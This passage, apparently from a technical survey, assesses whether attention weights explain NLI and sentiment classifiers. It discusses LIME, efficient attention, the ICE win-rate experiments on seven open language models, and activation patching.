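Suppose a review contains "superb" with an attention weight of 0.3 and a score of 4, "dull" with 0.3 and −4, and "film" with 0.4 and 0, and that the placeholder contributes nothing. Attention ranks "film" first and the other two equal. LIME gives "superb" 1.8, "dull" −1.8 and "film" 0, which describes what the model did much better. Lopardo and colleagues concluded that methods like LIME can offer more valuable insights than attention weights, because the weights leave out everything the model computes after them and can never be negative.

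When a model has several attention heads, their weights also have to be combined. If one of six heads gives a word a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.15 and the maximum is 0.9. Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging and taking the maximum, both common choices, can lead to very different explanations.

Their formula for the gradient connects with two earlier findings. For one head, the gradient with respect to a word's embedding is α_t times

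W_vᵀ w + (s_t − Σ_r α_r s_r) W_kᵀ q / √d

where w holds the classifier's weights, q is the start token's query, and W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys. The whole expression is multiplied by α_t, so some correlation between attention and gradients follows from the algebra, as it did for the recurrent models without an encoder. The second term contains the difference that made ESIM's attention saliency vanish when an alignment was certain. The first term doesn't vanish, so a word's gradient survives in that case.

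The theorems are right about what attention omits, but they support LIME less than they seem to. In this model, α_t s_t is each word's exact contribution, and anyone with access to the model could plot it without LIME. A deep transformer has no such exact quantity, and the theorems don't apply to it. Lopardo and colleagues list what their model leaves out, including further layers, residual connections and other non-linear steps. Their experiments were on sentiment, not NLI.

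Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention against a 2020 proof by Brunner and colleagues about whether a head's output determines its attention weights. The output is AT, where A is the matrix of weights and each row of T is the vector that one position contributes. In BERT, the rows of T span at most 64 dimensions. With more than 64 positions, the weights can change in ways that cancel out in the sum, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. If the weights must still sum to one, this requires more than 65 positions.

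Naim and Asher accept the algebra but not the conclusion that the weights explain nothing. They remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder efficient attention, which is the same for all sets of weights that produce the same output. They also claim that it is always a probability distribution, with no negative weights, which would make it easy to interpret.

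That last claim is false. Three words whose vectors are single numbers are enough to show it:

| Word | Vector | Original weight | Efficient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nap | 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| playing | −1 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| garden | 0 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Both sets of weights sum to one and give an output of 0.97, but the efficient weight of "playing" is negative. "Garden" contributes nothing, yet its weight rises from 0.01 to 0.33, because the projection picks the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give the same output, and that set tends to be the most even. This rule makes the efficient weights unique, but it has nothing to do with what the model computed.

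The experiments don't support the idea either. Naim and Asher used Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTM classifiers and trained adversaries, and reported that an original model and its adversary have nearly the same efficient attention. The differences are negligible by one of their measures, but by another, a weighted Euclidean distance, the efficient weights differ by 0.15 to 0.70 depending on the dataset, while the predictions differ by only 0.01 to 0.17.

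The proof by Brunner and colleagues matters less for NLI than either side suggests. Atanasova and colleagues report an average of 27 tokens per e-SNLI pair, far below the 64 dimensions of a BERT head, so the head's output on a typical pair will usually determine its weights without any projection. But people want an explanation of the label, and many different outputs of a head lead to the same label. Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights had to preserve only the prediction. Effective attention preserves the whole output vector, but it does not rule out other weights that change that vector and still give the same prediction.

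### Seven language models on e-SNLI

*ICE*, by Basu and Chakraborty, introduced in the first section, is the broadest test of attention as an explanation of NLI decisions in large language models. They tested seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI and three datasets for sentiment and news topics, using 500 examples from each dataset.

For each example, they kept the fifth of the tokens with the highest attention scores and either deleted or replaced the rest. Then they computed how much of the prediction remained:

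(s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

where the three scores are the model's scores for its original answer with the kept tokens, with an empty input and with the full input. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attention set beats, so 50% is chance level.

In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for no text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, which keeps 79% of the increase over 0.50, and the pair beats 46 of 50 random sets (92%). If other words replace the removed ones, the score is 0.61, which keeps 39% of the increase, and the pair beats 68% of random sets.

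The replacement words come from other examples in the same dataset. Basu and Chakraborty exclude words that indicate a label, so that the replacements don't determine the answer by themselves. The table shows average win rates on e-SNLI, in percent.

| Model | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.4 | 42.6 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 85.2 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
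| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 77.3 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Mistral (7B) | 71.1 | 67.5 | 50.7 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 66.6 | 65.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 64.0 | 68.2 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 63.7 | 65.5 | 55.2 |

These results support attention more strongly than most of the results on recurrent models do. When words were deleted, attention beat random word selection in all seven models and beat the gradient in six. When words were replaced, attention still did clearly better than chance in six models. Basu and Chakraborty recommend attention over gradients for NLI.

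They call an explanation faithful if it beats random words more than 60% of the time, but beating random words is a low bar. At DeepSeek's 63.7%, about 18 of 50 random sets of words preserve the answer at least as well as the words that attention picks. Someone looking at the heat map would surely expect the highlighted words to do better.

### Why deletion and replacement disagree

Llama 3.2 has the highest win rate for attention under deletion and the lowest under replacement, where attention's top words do worse than random ones. Both operations can themselves affect the result. Deletion reduces the garden pair to about three words, such as "playing" in the premise and "taking" and "nap" in the hypothesis, and inputs like that are rare in the model's training data. Replacement keeps the length but surrounds the same three words with fragments of other captions. Basu and Chakraborty point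 out that this filler can compete with the words under test.

In NLI, the filler can change the correct answer as well as compete with the selected words. Suppose attention selects "playing" and "fun" in the entailment pair. The filler then adds claims to the hypothesis that the premise doesn't support, so an accurate model *should* stop predicting entailment. Deletion can instead remove unsupported claims, as when deleting "with her family" from the neutral hypothesis removes what made it neutral. The random sets are treated the same way, which cancels some of these effects, but a set of words can easily have an advantage under one operation and not the other.

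In Llama 3.2, the gradient-based win rate hardly changed, from 83.7% under deletion to 83.4% under replacement. So the filler didn't make every explanation fail, and the problem must be the words selected by attention. Perhaps many of them were attention sinks or punctuation, which could help hold a three-word fragment together but be useless among random nouns. Listing the selected words would be a quick way to check this.

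The way Basu and Chakraborty turned attention into word scores makes this more plausible. They averaged the weights over all layers and heads, including every inactive head that had put its weight on an attention sink. The average is still a square grid, and they don't say how they reduced it to one score per word. They could have used the last position's row, or averaged the attention that each word receives. In a decoder, the second method favours early words. If every position in a 19-token input spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token would receive 19% of all the attention and the last 0.3%. They acknowledge that analysing particular layers or heads might tell us more.

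The win rate for attention also depends on the wording of the prompt. With three different e-SNLI prompts for GPT-2, it was 63.7%, 95.5% and 65.9%. GPT-2's accuracy with these prompts was between 31% and 34%, no better than guessing, so the scores in those runs can't explain a successful inference from premise to hypothesis. If the model mostly gives one label whatever the input, words that preserve its answer may have little to do with either sentence.

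This also weakens the GPT-2 evidence for the earlier finding that faithfulness doesn't correlate with overlap with human highlights. But the finding doesn't depend on GPT-2, since the correlations for attention in DeepSeek and Mistral were also close to zero (0.03 and 0.02).

All seven models are small by the standards of late 2026, and outsiders can't run this test on the strongest closed models because their attention weights aren't public. The test also scores words one at a time, so it ignores the links between words that made attention attractive for NLI. Sun makes the same objection to single-word scores in fact-checking that Chen, Feng and colleagues made in NLI.

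### Intervening on heads

Removing words shows which ones affect a model's decision, but not whether they affect it through attention. Researchers have to change the attention itself to test that. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, the main difficulty is that heads can be both specialised and redundant. Switching off a head that aligns verbs may have no effect if another head also aligns them.

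*Causal Head Gating* (2025) learns a multiplier for every attention head in a model at once and uses the results to sort the heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that are irrelevant. Researchers add these multipliers to test the model, whereas an LSTM's gates are part of the model itself. The method scores heads rather than words, but it would still be useful for NLI because it would show which of BERT's 144 attention grids are worth drawing.

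Activation patching is a finer tool. A researcher copies an internal state from a run on one input into a run on a slightly different input, then checks whether the first run's answer comes back. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses patching to trace how small Qwen3 models and GPT-2 decide whether to refer to two entities together, as "they" does. The altered inputs replace the second entity with one that is less likely to be grouped with the first. The study also uses path patching, which resets everything downstream of the changed component to its original values to isolate that component's direct effect.

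A single successful patch is weak evidence for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a convincing case needs several results that agree: patching should restore the behaviour, removing the components should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples. Patching unrelated states serves as a control.

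Geiger and colleagues patched NLI models by swapping hidden states, but they did not test whether attention weights point to the components that matter. An experimenter could test this with the garden example by keeping the hypothesis "A kid is playing in the garden" and changing only the premise, from "A kid is playing in the garden" to "A kid is sleeping in the garden". The label should change from entailment to contradiction, and since only the premise differs, a hypothesis-only cue can't be responsible. The experimenter would then copy the output of one head at the hypothesis's "playing" from the first run into the second, and record how far the model moves back towards entailment. If the attention map is a faithful explanation, the heads with the most weight between the two verbs should have the largest effect, and heads with equally large weights on a separator should have almost none.
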